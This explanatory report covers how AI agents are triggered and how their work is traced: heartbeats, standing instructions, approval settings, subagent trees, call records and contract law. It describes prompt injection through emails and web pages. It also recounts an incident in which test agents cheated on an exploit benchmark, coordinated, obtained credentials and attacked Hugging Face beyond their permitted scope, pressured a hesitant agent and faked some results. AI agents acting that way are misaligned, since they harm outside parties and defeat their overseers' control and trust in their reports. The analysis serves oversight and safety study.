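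Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves behind this conclusion, which plot success against task length, can't support it. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 80% on the other half. It fails at the first step on 10.5% of all tasks. By the eleventh step, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the failure rate among the remaining tasks is only about 3%, even though the rate is constant within every task.

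Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models did the same task at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared, apparently mainly because the longer version gave the models longer lists to read. The difficulty of a step therefore depends partly on the rest of the task, so it is risky to predict performance on long runs from short ones.

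### What changed by 2026

Models became more accurate at individual steps, and many now reason at length before answering. In the running-total experiment, models trained to do this were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single call with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Under the simple formula, that corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps. Adding numbers is much easier than running a business, and a model could in principle do some of the additions in parallel. Still, no model of the AutoGPT era was nearly that reliable.

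The second assumption, that mistakes are permanent, also became less realistic. A coding agent that runs tests gets feedback from outside the model and can fix the mistakes they reveal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gets 95% of steps right, and that tests catch 90% of its mistakes, which it then always fixes. Its effective accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 99.5% per step. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 61% without any improvement in the model. This is why Anthropic advises users to give its agents a way to check their own work, preferably one with countable results.

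As loops became more reliable, writing them became an ordinary part of programming. *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) defines the practice as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". It quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying "I don't prompt Claude anymore", since he has loops that do it for him. Osmani is sceptical about parts of the practice and warns about the cost.

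Cherny's loops are Tallinn's master program with a more useful goal. Karnofsky was wrong that connecting a model to such a program would be neither easy nor tempting, at least for the models so far. It takes a few lines of code and saves the user a great deal of work, and competition gives companies another reason to offer it. His broader prediction has held up somewhat better. He expected developers to use a budding general AI in clearly safe ways, without giving it open-ended authority to intervene in the world. Many of today's loops have narrow goals, spending caps and permission rules. But people adopted them while agents still made plenty of mistakes, so they were evidently willing to connect a model before they were very confident that it was safe, contrary to his expectation.

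### What a run inherits from its calls

A system built from query-driven calls need not be query-driven itself, whether or not it is intelligent. For example, a function that adds 2 to a number runs only when called and always finishes. Suppose a loop feeds each result back into the function and stops when the result is exactly 10. If it starts from 0, the loop stops after five calls, but if it starts from 1, it goes from 9 to 11 and never stops.

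Like the adding function, the language model in an agent runs only when it is called. While the harness runs a test, the model is idle but the agent is still working. Each call to the model is query-driven, but the whole system is query-driven only if its builder writes a harness that stops and waits for a person.

Other properties do carry over from single steps to whole runs. If the harness provides no tool that can delete a file, a run of ten thousand calls can't delete one either, because the restriction applies at every step. A rule that the harness must get a person's approval before each call would also hold for the whole run, but the four-call repair job would then need four approvals.

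## How do schedules, events and standing instructions start AI agents?

The developer with the failing tests started that run by typing a request. Many agents now start without a new request, because someone gave them a standing instruction earlier and set up a program to trigger them. The trigger may be a scheduled time, a message from another service, or an estimate that the user would welcome help.

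Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that these agents are inactive most of the time. Companies call them "always-on" because that is how they seem to the user. An event starts a single run, after which the agent saves information about what happened and becomes inactive again. Each run uses the same loop as any other agent, and the difference is the ordinary software that determines when to make the first call.

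### Five ways to wake a model

| What starts the run | Who wrote the instruction, and when | What arrives after the person has left |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed schedule | The user, when saving the task | The data as they stand at each run |
| A message from another service | The user or a developer, when connecting the service | The message and whatever it refers to |
| A new item in a watched inbox or folder | The user, when setting up the rule | The item, which may come from a stranger |
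| A periodic self-check, or "heartbeat" | Partly the harness's developers, partly the user in a checklist | Anything new in the places the agent checks |
| A model that sees every event | Mostly the developers, in a general prompt | A stream of the user's own activity |

Schedules are the simplest way to start an agent. According to OpenAI's help pages, when ChatGPT's agent finishes a task, the user can click a clock icon to make it repeat daily, weekly or monthly. The original request then becomes a standing instruction, though the user wrote it for a single occasion and probably expected to read the result straight away. Later runs use the same wording, but the content of the websites and apps may have changed.

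A service usually reports an event through a webhook, a message that one program automatically sends to another when something happens. A payment company might use one to tell a shop that a customer has paid. Anthropic warns that if every service calls the agent directly, two events arriving together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. For example, if a customer paid for an order and cancelled it a second later, one run might send the goods while another refunded the money. Anthropic therefore recommends that every service write its events to a stored list, which a separate program reads before starting the agent. This program can also discard duplicates.

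Watching an inbox or a folder works in much the same way, but the rule applies to a place instead of one service's announcements. Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for long office tasks, can run "when an event occurs" or monitor something for changes, according to Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells its own workplace automation. OpenAI also offers workspace agents, which belong to a team and use its Codex software. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* reports that they can run on a schedule or respond to requests in Slack, a workplace chat program. One of OpenAI's examples monitors Slack, customer support channels and public forums, and turns what it finds into a prioritized list of work. An employee wrote that agent's instruction once, but much of the text it reads comes from customers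 and strangers.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a scheduled run without a fixed job. The user lets the agent check the current situation at regular intervals and decide whether anything needs doing.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can run on their own computers, starts its model every 30 minutes by default. The harness sends the model a fixed message, labelled as the user's, with instructions to read a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. A typical checklist might include scanning the inbox for anything urgent and noting what is missing if a task is blocked. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a set phrase, which the harness discards so that the user sees nothing.

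The harness discards the all-clear phrase along with up to 300 characters of other text in the same message. If a model gave the all-clear and then added "but your landlord wants an answer by five", the harness would discard the warning too. OpenClaw's documentation therefore tells developers to leave the phrase out of alerts.

The checklist can also affect how much the model decides for itself. If the file exists but is empty, the harness skips the heartbeat and doesn't call the model. If the file doesn't exist, the harness calls the model anyway, and the model has to work out what needs doing. A user who deleted the checklist to make the assistant do less would therefore give it more discretion.

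Users can also let the model rewrite the checklist. OpenClaw suggests a line that tells the model to replace the list with a better one if it becomes stale. After a few months, the user who allowed this may not have written any of the instructions the agent is following.

Other harnesses leave the model less to decide. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a version for its Hermes agent in which the user attaches one recurring instruction to a conversation, such as to check newly released software every ten minutes and report meaningful changes. The harness inserts the instruction only when the conversation is idle. The model still has to judge which changes are meaningful, but it doesn't have to choose its own task.

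Frequent heartbeats can be expensive. With one every half hour, OpenClaw runs 48 a day. By OpenClaw's estimate, each uses about 100,000 tokens if it includes the full conversation history. That adds up to 4.8 million tokens a day, mostly spent on checks that find nothing has happened. Starting each heartbeat in a fresh session reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, or at most 240,000 a day. Anthropic attributes the recent revival of always-on agents partly to models' better judgement and partly to lower costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its model Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

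### What may they do without asking?

OpenAI's dots are an example of how a company can set different limits for different actions. A dot is an assistant in ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched Muse, an agent designed for similar purposes. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to subscribers worldwide on the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

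Between conversations, an OpenAI dot can review its owner's connected apps and run scheduled checks. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) describes this research as read-only. For example, a dot might find that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and look up the shop's price-matching policy. It starts a refund request only after the owner approves, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. By Karnofsky's test, the dot is a tool until the owner approves, because it only displays what it has found, even though nobody asked it to look.

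Approvals for some other actions last for different lengths of time. A dot can sign in to a website with a saved password if the owner agrees. But Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) points out that the owner approves only the sign-in, after which the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the browser's cookies. Approving a sign-in is therefore somewhat like giving a standing instruction, since it gives the dot access for later visits that the owner may not have thought about. By contrast, the owner has to approve each purchase made with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced for eligible Pro subscribers in the United States, as Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Face ID Approval for Agent Purchases*. Changing a password is always left to the owner.

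Owners can add their own rules that block certain actions or require approval for them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* also describes general permission settings for connected apps. The strictest setting makes ChatGPT ask before it reads data, and the loosest lets it take any supported action. A middle setting allows changes that ChatGPT judges to be "low-risk". OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending an email, deleting a file and buying something.

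Anthropic's scheduled tasks handle the same problem differently, since a saved prompt can't count as approval during a later run. OpenClaw's heartbeat settings mostly control whether the user hears from the agent. By default, a heartbeat sends no message to any outside channel, and the web chat hides heartbeat prompts from its history. This avoids a lot of noise, but an owner could easily forget that the heartbeats are happening.

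### When is an interruption worth it?

Even an assistant that can only read and make suggestions becomes a nuisance if it interrupts too often. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described how a program could decide when to interrupt. His program, LookOut, read the user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or start on the appointment.

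Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that the user wants help, B the benefit of asking if they do, and C the cost of bothering them if they don't. Asking is better than staying silent if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a welcome question gains 8 points and an unwelcome one loses 2. The program should ask its question when p, the probability that the question is welcome, is above 2/10, or 20%. During a meeting, an unwelcome question might lose 8 points, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

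Going ahead without asking has a different threshold. Say it is worth 10 points if the user wants the help, because it also saves them from answering a question, but costs 30 points if they don't. Back at the desk, where an unwelcome question costs only 2, going ahead beats asking if

10p − 30(1 − p) > 8p − 2(1 − p)

The solution is p > 28/30, or about 93%. With these invented numbers, the program should stay silent below 20%, ask between 20% and 93%, and act above 93%. At p = 50%, the expected value is 3 points for asking and −10 for acting.

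Unlike Ferreira's threshold for initiative, Horvitz's follows directly from stated costs and benefits, so a builder who disagrees with it can dispute a specific number. Someone still has to supply those numbers, and users differ a lot in how much they mind being surprised by a calendar entry they didn't ask for. The simple rule also treats each interruption separately. Unless the cost C rises with each suggestion, ten in an hour might all pass the test and still lead the user to switch the assistant off.

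### Does the decision need a language model?

An assistant that monitors every event has to make Horvitz's decision constantly. One desktop demo checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, and a language model reads the activity history each time, even if it doesn't interrupt the user. If 1% of those checks led to an unwanted interruption, the user would get 2.4 an hour.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, built a much smaller program to decide when to offer help. It turns a user's session into a graph that connects each event, such as an edit or a page visit, to the files, apps and pages involved. Two edits to the same script therefore connect to the same point, even if other work came between them. The program uses the graph to calculate the probability that the current event warrants help and to score files or pages for relevance.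 If the probability is at least 0.5, it calls a language model to write a suggestion.

The researchers used a public benchmark of desktop activity to compare this controller with other decision methods. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it scores a random event that needed help above a random one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What makes the decision | AUC | Time per event on a server |
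|---|---|---|
| Graph controller | 0.738 | 11 milliseconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B, answering yes or no | 0.668 | 40 milliseconds |
| Qwen3-8B, answering yes or no | 0.644 | 79 milliseconds |
| A version of Qwen3-0.6B that writes a suggestion first | 0.505 | 3,927 milliseconds |

They then attached the controller to 14 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They scored the suggestions with F1, which combines precision (the share of suggestions that were right) and recall (the share of opportunities the assistant caught). F1 rose for every model, by an average of 16.7 points. Qwen3-8B improved the most. On its own, it caught 99% of the opportunities, but only 15% of its suggestions were right. With the controller, it caught 97% of the opportunities, and 57% of its suggestions were right.

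Most of that improvement probably didn't come from better timing. When the researchers kept the rest of the system but called the language model on every event, the average F1 fell by only 3.2 points. Replacing the relevant files and pages with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points. GPT-5.4 gained just 3.1 points from the full system, so a strong model may benefit less from the controller. The language models in the table are also small, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the best current models would choose when to act. But it does show that a lightweight program on an ordinary laptop can make that choice at least as well as a small language model.

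The controller isn't ready to use with Horvitz's rule, however, because the rule requires accurate probabilities, and the controller's differed from how often help was appropriate by about 33 percentage points on average. A cutoff of 0.5 worked well on this benchmark, and moving it to 0.4 or 0.6 made little difference. But a builder who wanted thresholds of 20% for questions and 93% for actions would have to correct the probabilities first.

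If a builder used such a controller, a program with 1.16 million trainable parameters would initiate the assistant's actions. It would be attached to a fixed text encoder about a hundred times that size. The much more capable language model would run only when this program called it.

### Keeping a calendar from other people's chats

Timing is harder to get right when people keep changing their plans. *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether agents could keep a user's calendar up to date by reading the user's chats, without instructions about any particular message. The chats are artificial, but they include negotiations, jokes, several conversations at once and plans that don't involve the user. At each interval, the agent receives the new messages and can add, change or delete events, or leave the calendar unchanged.

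GPT-5.1 got 26.7% of the calendars completely right, although it handled about half of the individual events correctly. The most common fault was making unnecessary changes. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the calendar in more than 90% of the intervals that needed no change, but missed only about 22% of the intervals that did need one. Requiring it to reason first about whether a response was necessary lowered the rate of unnecessary changes to 40.8%.

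Cancellations were especially difficult because people often cancel without saying so outright. Only 38.4% of the events DeepSeek-V3.2 deleted should have been deleted, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5.1.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably score higher. Overreacting might be sensible in some settings, since by Horvitz's rule ten unnecessary reminders are better than a missed flight. But a wrong deletion can also make someone miss an appointment, and DeepSeek-V3.2 erred on the side of acting with deletions too.

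### Instructions that outlive their reasons

A standing instruction can cause trouble even if the agent understands it perfectly, because it is less likely than a new request to match what the user currently wants. Somebody who saved an instruction in March may have changed jobs by October or forgotten about it.

Reynar gives the example of an agency with 40 employees. A software vendor emails the office manager that the agency's annual plan will renew on 1 November instead of 1 December, at a new rate. The operations lead had planned to cut paid seats before 1 December. According to Reynar, the office manager's dot might notice the email but would flag it to the office manager, while the operations lead's dot works from different apps and may never see it.

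Suppose the operations lead had already scheduled an agent to cut the seats on 25 November. The agent would start on time, cut the right number of seats and report success, more than three weeks after the agency had paid for another year. Anyone who checked the run against its instruction would find no mistake. A better instruction would have been to look up the renewal date every week and cut the seats seven days before it. The agent could then adjust if the renewal date changed, but only if somebody updated the record, and the instruction would still assume that the agency wanted fewer seats.

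The longer a standing instruction runs, the more likely it is to have become wrong. If it has a 2% chance of becoming wrong each week, the probability that it is still right after a year is 0.98⁵², or about 35%. The 2% figure is invented, and the actual risk depends on the instruction. "Back up my files every night" is likely to be right for years, while "keep chasing the supplier for a quote" could be wrong within days.

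Developers have some protection against this. OpenClaw's standard heartbeat message includes an instruction not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, presumably because a model with a long history and no current task would otherwise resume an old one. But the message also includes an instruction to follow the checklist strictly, and an old checklist may be as outdated as an old chat. The option to let the model update a stale checklist helps only if the model can detect that it is stale, which again requires it to recognize when people have changed their minds. Claude Code's loop avoids the issue by deleting itself after seven days, but this sometimes stops work that the user still wanted. Users can also pause or cancel a standing instruction themselves, but they have to remember that it exists.

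### When an outsider supplies the event

The vendor's email in Reynar's example was genuine, but an agent that starts whenever an email arrives will start for anyone who knows the address, and it will then read whatever the sender wrote.

This lets outsiders cause runs, which cost money and may crowd out useful work even if each one ends harmlessly. Outsiders may also be able to change what the agent does during a run through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that the model is supposed to treat only as information. Language models receive their owner's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same input, so they can confuse the two. In Ferreira's terms, the stranger has no authority to command the system, but the model must recognize this every time.

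Prompt injection can also affect agents that act only when a user asks. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's agent faces this danger when a user signs it in to websites or connects apps, even in tasks the user has just requested. Its safeguards include monitoring for such attacks, asking the user to confirm high-impact actions, and requiring supervision on certain sites, but OpenAI acknowledges that they don't remove all the risk. Xcelcor reports that it gives a similar warning about hidden instructions on the web pages that dots visit.

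When an agent watches an inbox, an outsider can choose when it starts work by sending an email. The sender also chooses the material, could send it at three in the morning, and can try again the next night. By contrast, a person who asks an agent to summarise a web page has picked the page and will probably read the result soon afterwards.

Limiting what a run may do therefore matters more when outsiders can start it. If a run's tools are all read-only, a misleading email can distort what the agent reports to its owner, but it can't make the agent delete a file. Requiring the owner to approve each purchase also helps, if the owner can see why the agent is asking. ChatGPT's approval cards for connected apps describe the app and the proposed action. If an email started the run, the owner would also want to know who sent it.

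## When AI systems call one another, who started the work?

AI systems increasingly start one another, so one person's request can lead to dozens or even hundreds of runs. If every run has a single caller, anyone with complete records can trace it back to the originator, the person who made the first request. Tracing is harder when two agents keep triggering each other, when several events start one run together, or when agents take up goals from messages they happen to find. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI had launched for a test joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, though no person had requested the attack.

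### How one agent starts another

A subagent is a separate agent that a main agent starts by sending it a description of a job. In Codex, the subagent works on the same files as the main agent but has its own conversation, and it reports back when it finishes (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*). The main agent's model requests a subagent as it would any other action, such as printing a README. The harness responds by making the first call of a new run.

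An orchestrator is whatever divides a job and hands out the parts. In older systems it was often ordinary code, and the builders fixed the number of agents and their roles in advance. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three newer products in which the main agent decides during the run whether to start subagents, when, and how many. The table gives medians for the runs that had subagents, as a percentage of the run's duration.

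| Product | How the main agent starts others | First subagent starts at | Last subagent ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Gives out single jobs and keeps working | 4.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Code | Writes a script that launches them in stages | 22.1% | 100.0% |
| Kimi Code | Launches a batch and waits for all of it | 26.0% | 93.6% |

In one Kimi Code run, the main agent had 40 minutes to rebuild a program. After 17.5 minutes, it launched 20 subagents within 11 seconds and waited for the whole batch, assuming they had up to two hours. Only two had reported back when time ran out, and the resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests.

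Agents from different companies can request work from one another through shared protocols such as Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025. One agent publishes a description of what it can do, and another sends it a task in a standard format. The receiving agent may not be able to tell whether a person prompted the request.

A program can also cause a call when it finishes. In *Sema Code* (2026), a design for building coding agents into other software, a slow job runs in the background while the user keeps talking to the agent. When the job ends, the harness adds a notice to the agent's history. This triggers a model call to process the result, by which time the user may have left.

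### 85 calls from one request

Suppose a person asks an agent to organise a conference. The agent starts four subagents, for the venue, the travel, the speakers and the budget. Each of them starts four more, and each of those starts another four. Counting only the calls that start an agent, and not the many that each harness then makes to its model, the total is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85

A person made one of these calls, or about 1.2%. In general, if every agent starts b others for d levels, there are (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1) calls. A fourth level would bring the total to 341 and reduce the person's share to 0.3%. This growth is a good reason for builders to limit the number of levels.

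The originator can be easy to find even when the human share is tiny. Each of the 85 agents has exactly one caller, and even the agents at the bottom are only four steps from the person. The request is more likely to get distorted, because every agent writes the next one's instructions. "Somewhere nice, but watch the cost" might become "find venues under $5,000" and then "list the cheapest halls". Li and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in 1,062 runs and found 23 instances in which a main agent left task requirements out of a subagent's instructions. That is reassuringly few, but the runs used coding benchmarks, which come with more detailed written requirements than most people's requests.

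### How many subagents does a request start?

Codex doesn't start subagents unless the user's request permits them. Lyu and colleagues added a sentence letting the main agent delegate when useful and choose how many subagents to start. The main agent then delegated in every run, starting a median of 7 to 10 subagents depending on the setup. The user therefore decided whether there would be subagents and left almost everything else about them to the model.

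On 30 randomly chosen tasks that involved rebuilding a program, that one sentence raised the average cost with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, from $5.69 to $18.32. The share of tests passed rose from 76.2% to 77.4%.

The number of subagents also depends on the job. Across the 354 tasks that Li and colleagues gave to each product, agents started an average of 6.69 subagents on easy tasks and 15.84 on hard ones. On the hard tasks in LoopsBench, a collection of long programming projects, Claude Code started an average of 133.69 subagents, with about 25 active at the busiest moment. Of the roughly 135 agents involved, a person had started only one. Someone who types equally long requests for an easy project and a hard one may not know that the hard one will start many times as many runs.

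### Circles and merged events

All of these runs form trees, in which each agent has one caller. Agents that respond to messages can also form a circle.

Suppose a shop's agent answers every email from suppliers, and a supplier's agent answers every email from customers. A manager at the shop emails the supplier to ask about a late delivery. The supplier's agent gives a new date. The shop's agent thanks it and asks to hear about any changes. The supplier's agent confirms and offers further help, and the shop's agent thanks it again. If each reply takes five minutes, the two agents exchange 288 emails a day.

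Each agent is query-driven, since it is idle until an email arrives and stops once it has answered. Each company's log correctly shows an outside request at the start of every run. Yet the two agents would keep emailing each other without any further human messages until they hit some limit. The manager started the exchange, but that doesn't explain the two-hundredth email, because the first reply had already answered the question. An automatic out-of-office notice could have started the same loop without any person. The agents could break the loop by adding a count to each message and stopping at, say, ten, but only if both companies' agents pass the count along.

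A different problem arises when a program collects events and starts one run to deal with all of them. Suppose the shop does this every ten minutes, and one batch contains a customer's complaint about a broken lamp, a stock system's warning that lamps are running low, and a discount offer from the supplier's agent. The shop's agent orders 200 lamps and sends the customer a new one. Any one of the three events would have been enough to start the run, so none of them was necessary.

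It makes more sense to ask what started each action than what started the whole run. The customer's complaint led to the replacement lamp. The low stock led to the order, and the discount may be why the order was for 200 lamps instead of 50. No one specifically asked for that order, although someone at the shop presumably gave the agent a standing instruction to keep lamps in stock.

### The attack on Hugging Face

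The July 2026 incident was a much larger case of agents influencing one another. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software through one specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's developers estimate that the specified flaw gives no way into about 30 to 40% of the target programs. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. One found that it could leave notes in an internal service that all the agents used, and it asked for help there. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged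 more than 70,000 messages and files through the service.

The attack grew out of this search for ways to cheat. One agent thought Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold something useful, so it asked the other agents for login details. The next day a second agent found some and posted them. A day later that agent found a security hole, a third agent confirmed it on the message board, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Most wanted to learn how the test was scored. They believed a grader would reject answers obtained by the wrong method, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

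Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this. The instructions restricted each agent to the specified flaw, and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

OpenAI's researchers had launched all the agents, so the human-initiated share of runs was 100%, and each run was a single step from a person. A record of who launched each agent would have shown nothing unusual, because the agents influenced runs that were already under way. Hundreds of agents ended up doing something that nobody wanted. In the conference example, by contrast, a person starts about 1% of the agents, and all of them may be doing what the person wanted.

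One agent, PHASEONE[big], acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through other agents. But assignments don't seem to explain most of the recruitment. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals, 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason, while 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it (an agent could have several reasons). AI agents categorised the reasons, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the results in detail, so the exact numbers may be off. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most agents joined because the attack seemed to serve a goal they already had.

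Messages from other agents could still influence an agent that hesitated. OpenAI describes one that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noting in its reasoning that the user had asked it to attack only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. That agent had no authority over Hugging Face or the test, but OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. Wijk and colleagues report that a researcher suggested this may be because training had taught the models to collaborate with other agents in some settings. At least one agent, however, judged another agent's activity to be malicious and decided not to take part.

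Several parties could be called the originator of the attack, but none fits well. The attack wouldn't have happened if the researchers hadn't launched the test, but they didn't request it. The agent that requested login details had no information about what others would do with them. If the agent that found the security hole had failed, one of the hundreds of others might have found it.

It is fair to say that "no human directed" the attack, in the sense that nobody asked for it, but people chose conditions that made an attack more likely. By its own account, OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

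### Names, signatures and call records

Builders can try to keep the originator traceable by labelling agents, signing their authority, or recording who called whom. Each method preserves different information along the chain of calls.

An agent identifier is a name or number attached to everything an agent does. It shows which agent acted, but not for whom. It also has to be hard to fake. On the message board, agents chose their own names and could post under anyone else's, and one admitted impersonating another by accident.

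Signed delegation is meant to show whom an agent acts for. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. A traveller could sign a statement that agent A may spend up to $200 on hotels before Friday. Agent A could then sign a statement that agent B may book one night for up to $120, and the hotel could check both signatures before accepting the booking. A program can easily confirm that each permission is no wider than the one before it.

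Totals are harder to control. Suppose the conference agent has signed permission to spend $200, and every agent passes the same permission to the four it starts. The 64 agents at the bottom could then spend a total of $12,800 without any of them exceeding its signed limit. As with the shop's discount codes, somebody has to keep count. The purpose of the request can also get lost, because a signature on "list the cheapest halls" proves who approved that instruction but not that the person who made the original request would have wanted it.

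The agents in the July incident invented their own signing scheme after the impersonation. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 of them had posted public keys, and the agents had sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from the same agent as earlier messages signed with that key. But the chain of signatures began with a name that an agent had claimed for itself, not with a person, so a "GO" with a valid signature could still be unauthorised. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

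A call record gives each call a number and stores the number of the call that caused it. Anyone with complete records could rebuild the conference tree. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a paper on recording the work of coding agents, finds that two common tracing systems don't by default connect sessions in different tools, even if the same developer is using both. When work passes from one tool to the other, the records stay separate unless someone writes extra code to join them. Such systems are also designed to send the text of each prompt to a central store, but a coding agent's prompts may contain private code or passwords. A company that leaves out the text for this reason will know that A called B, but not what A asked for.

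A record that allows only one cause per call can't describe the lamp order correctly either. In the July incident, a record of calls alone would have missed the links between agents. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct those links from the messages that agents wrote and read. They estimate from a sample of 100 messages that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most transcripts had small gaps, and at least 96 of about 1,300 contained results that agents had faked, apparently as small tests. The investigation took six days at OpenAI and roughly $400,000 worth of model use. AI agents that managed large trees of subagents did much of the analysis, and the investigators warn that these agents were often unreliable.

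### Who is bound by a contract that no person read?

Contract law can assign responsibility without reconstructing every step, by attributing what a program does to the person who uses it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for American states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer.

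The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to "initiate an action" or respond to records, without review by an individual. In one of its examples, a car maker's computer sends an order when certain conditions are met, and a supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment. Under the Massachusetts version, two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing.

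The official comments call an electronic agent a tool, and state that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. They still treat the agent as a tool when it initiates transactions after someone has activated it. The drafters also foresaw programs that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

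UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted in 2024, is a more recent attempt at a general rule. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and its model law has legal force only in countries that enact it. The parties to a contract may agree on their own procedure for attributing a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

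The rule is most open to dispute when the outcome is unexpected. Suppose the shop's agent orders 20,000 lamps instead of 200. Under the basic rule, the order is the shop's. But UNCITRAL offers countries an optional article under which the supplier couldn't rely on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it. This seems fair when a person at the supplier reads the order and sees an obvious mistake. It is harder to apply when another agent accepts the order within a second, since a court would have to decide what the supplier should have known. The supplier could also argue that anyone who uses a language model should expect it to do something strange occasionally.

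Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) sets a different rule. Someone who uses an electronic agent is bound whether or not they reviewed the terms, but the party dealing with that agent is bound only if a person on their side could have reviewed the terms beforehand. If both sides use agents, who is bound can depend heavily on whether a person had a real opportunity to review the terms.

When agents call one another, it can also be unclear who "uses" the system. If a traveller's agent hires another company's agent to book a hotel, both the traveller and that company could be said to use the second agent, and the hotel may not know of either. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft standard terms that businesses can use to try to settle such questions in advance, but as of May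 the European Law Institute had not approved them.

These rules concern the parties to a contract, so they can't determine who is responsible for an attack on a company outside that contract. One principle in UNCITRAL's text applies beyond disputes over attribution. Unless another law provides otherwise, nobody escapes the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because they used an automated system.

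## What becomes of a "call" in robots and live voice models?

Tracing a chain of calls is informative only if different calls have different causes. In robots and live voice models, a clock triggers nearly all of them. The software that moves a robot may run 50 times a second. Live voice and video models receive new input at least once a second, whether or not anyone is speaking to them, and the right output is usually silence. Initiative in these systems therefore depends on what they output rather than on what activates them.

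### Fifty updates a second

A control loop is a program that reads some sensors, calculates a command for the motors, sends it and repeats at a fixed rate. Suppose a robot's arm is at 80 degrees and should be at 90. Every 20 milliseconds, the program reads the angle and drives the motor enough to close a tenth of the remaining gap. After one update the arm is at 81 degrees, after two it is at 81.9, and after 22 updates, or 0.44 seconds, it is within one degree of the target. The loop must keep running after that, because gravity pulls the arm down and somebody may bump into it. The whole loop is a reactive system in Harel and Pnueli's sense, although each update is a small transformational computation.

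In many newer robots, a neural network called a policy does the calculation. If oₜ stands for what the sensors report at update t, ℓ for an instruction in words and π for the policy, the robot's action is

aₜ = π(oₜ, ℓ)

The clock determines when this happens, and the sensor readings change every time. The person's input enters only through ℓ, which may stay the same for thousands of updates. The way to find out what a person contributed is therefore to check who last changed ℓ.

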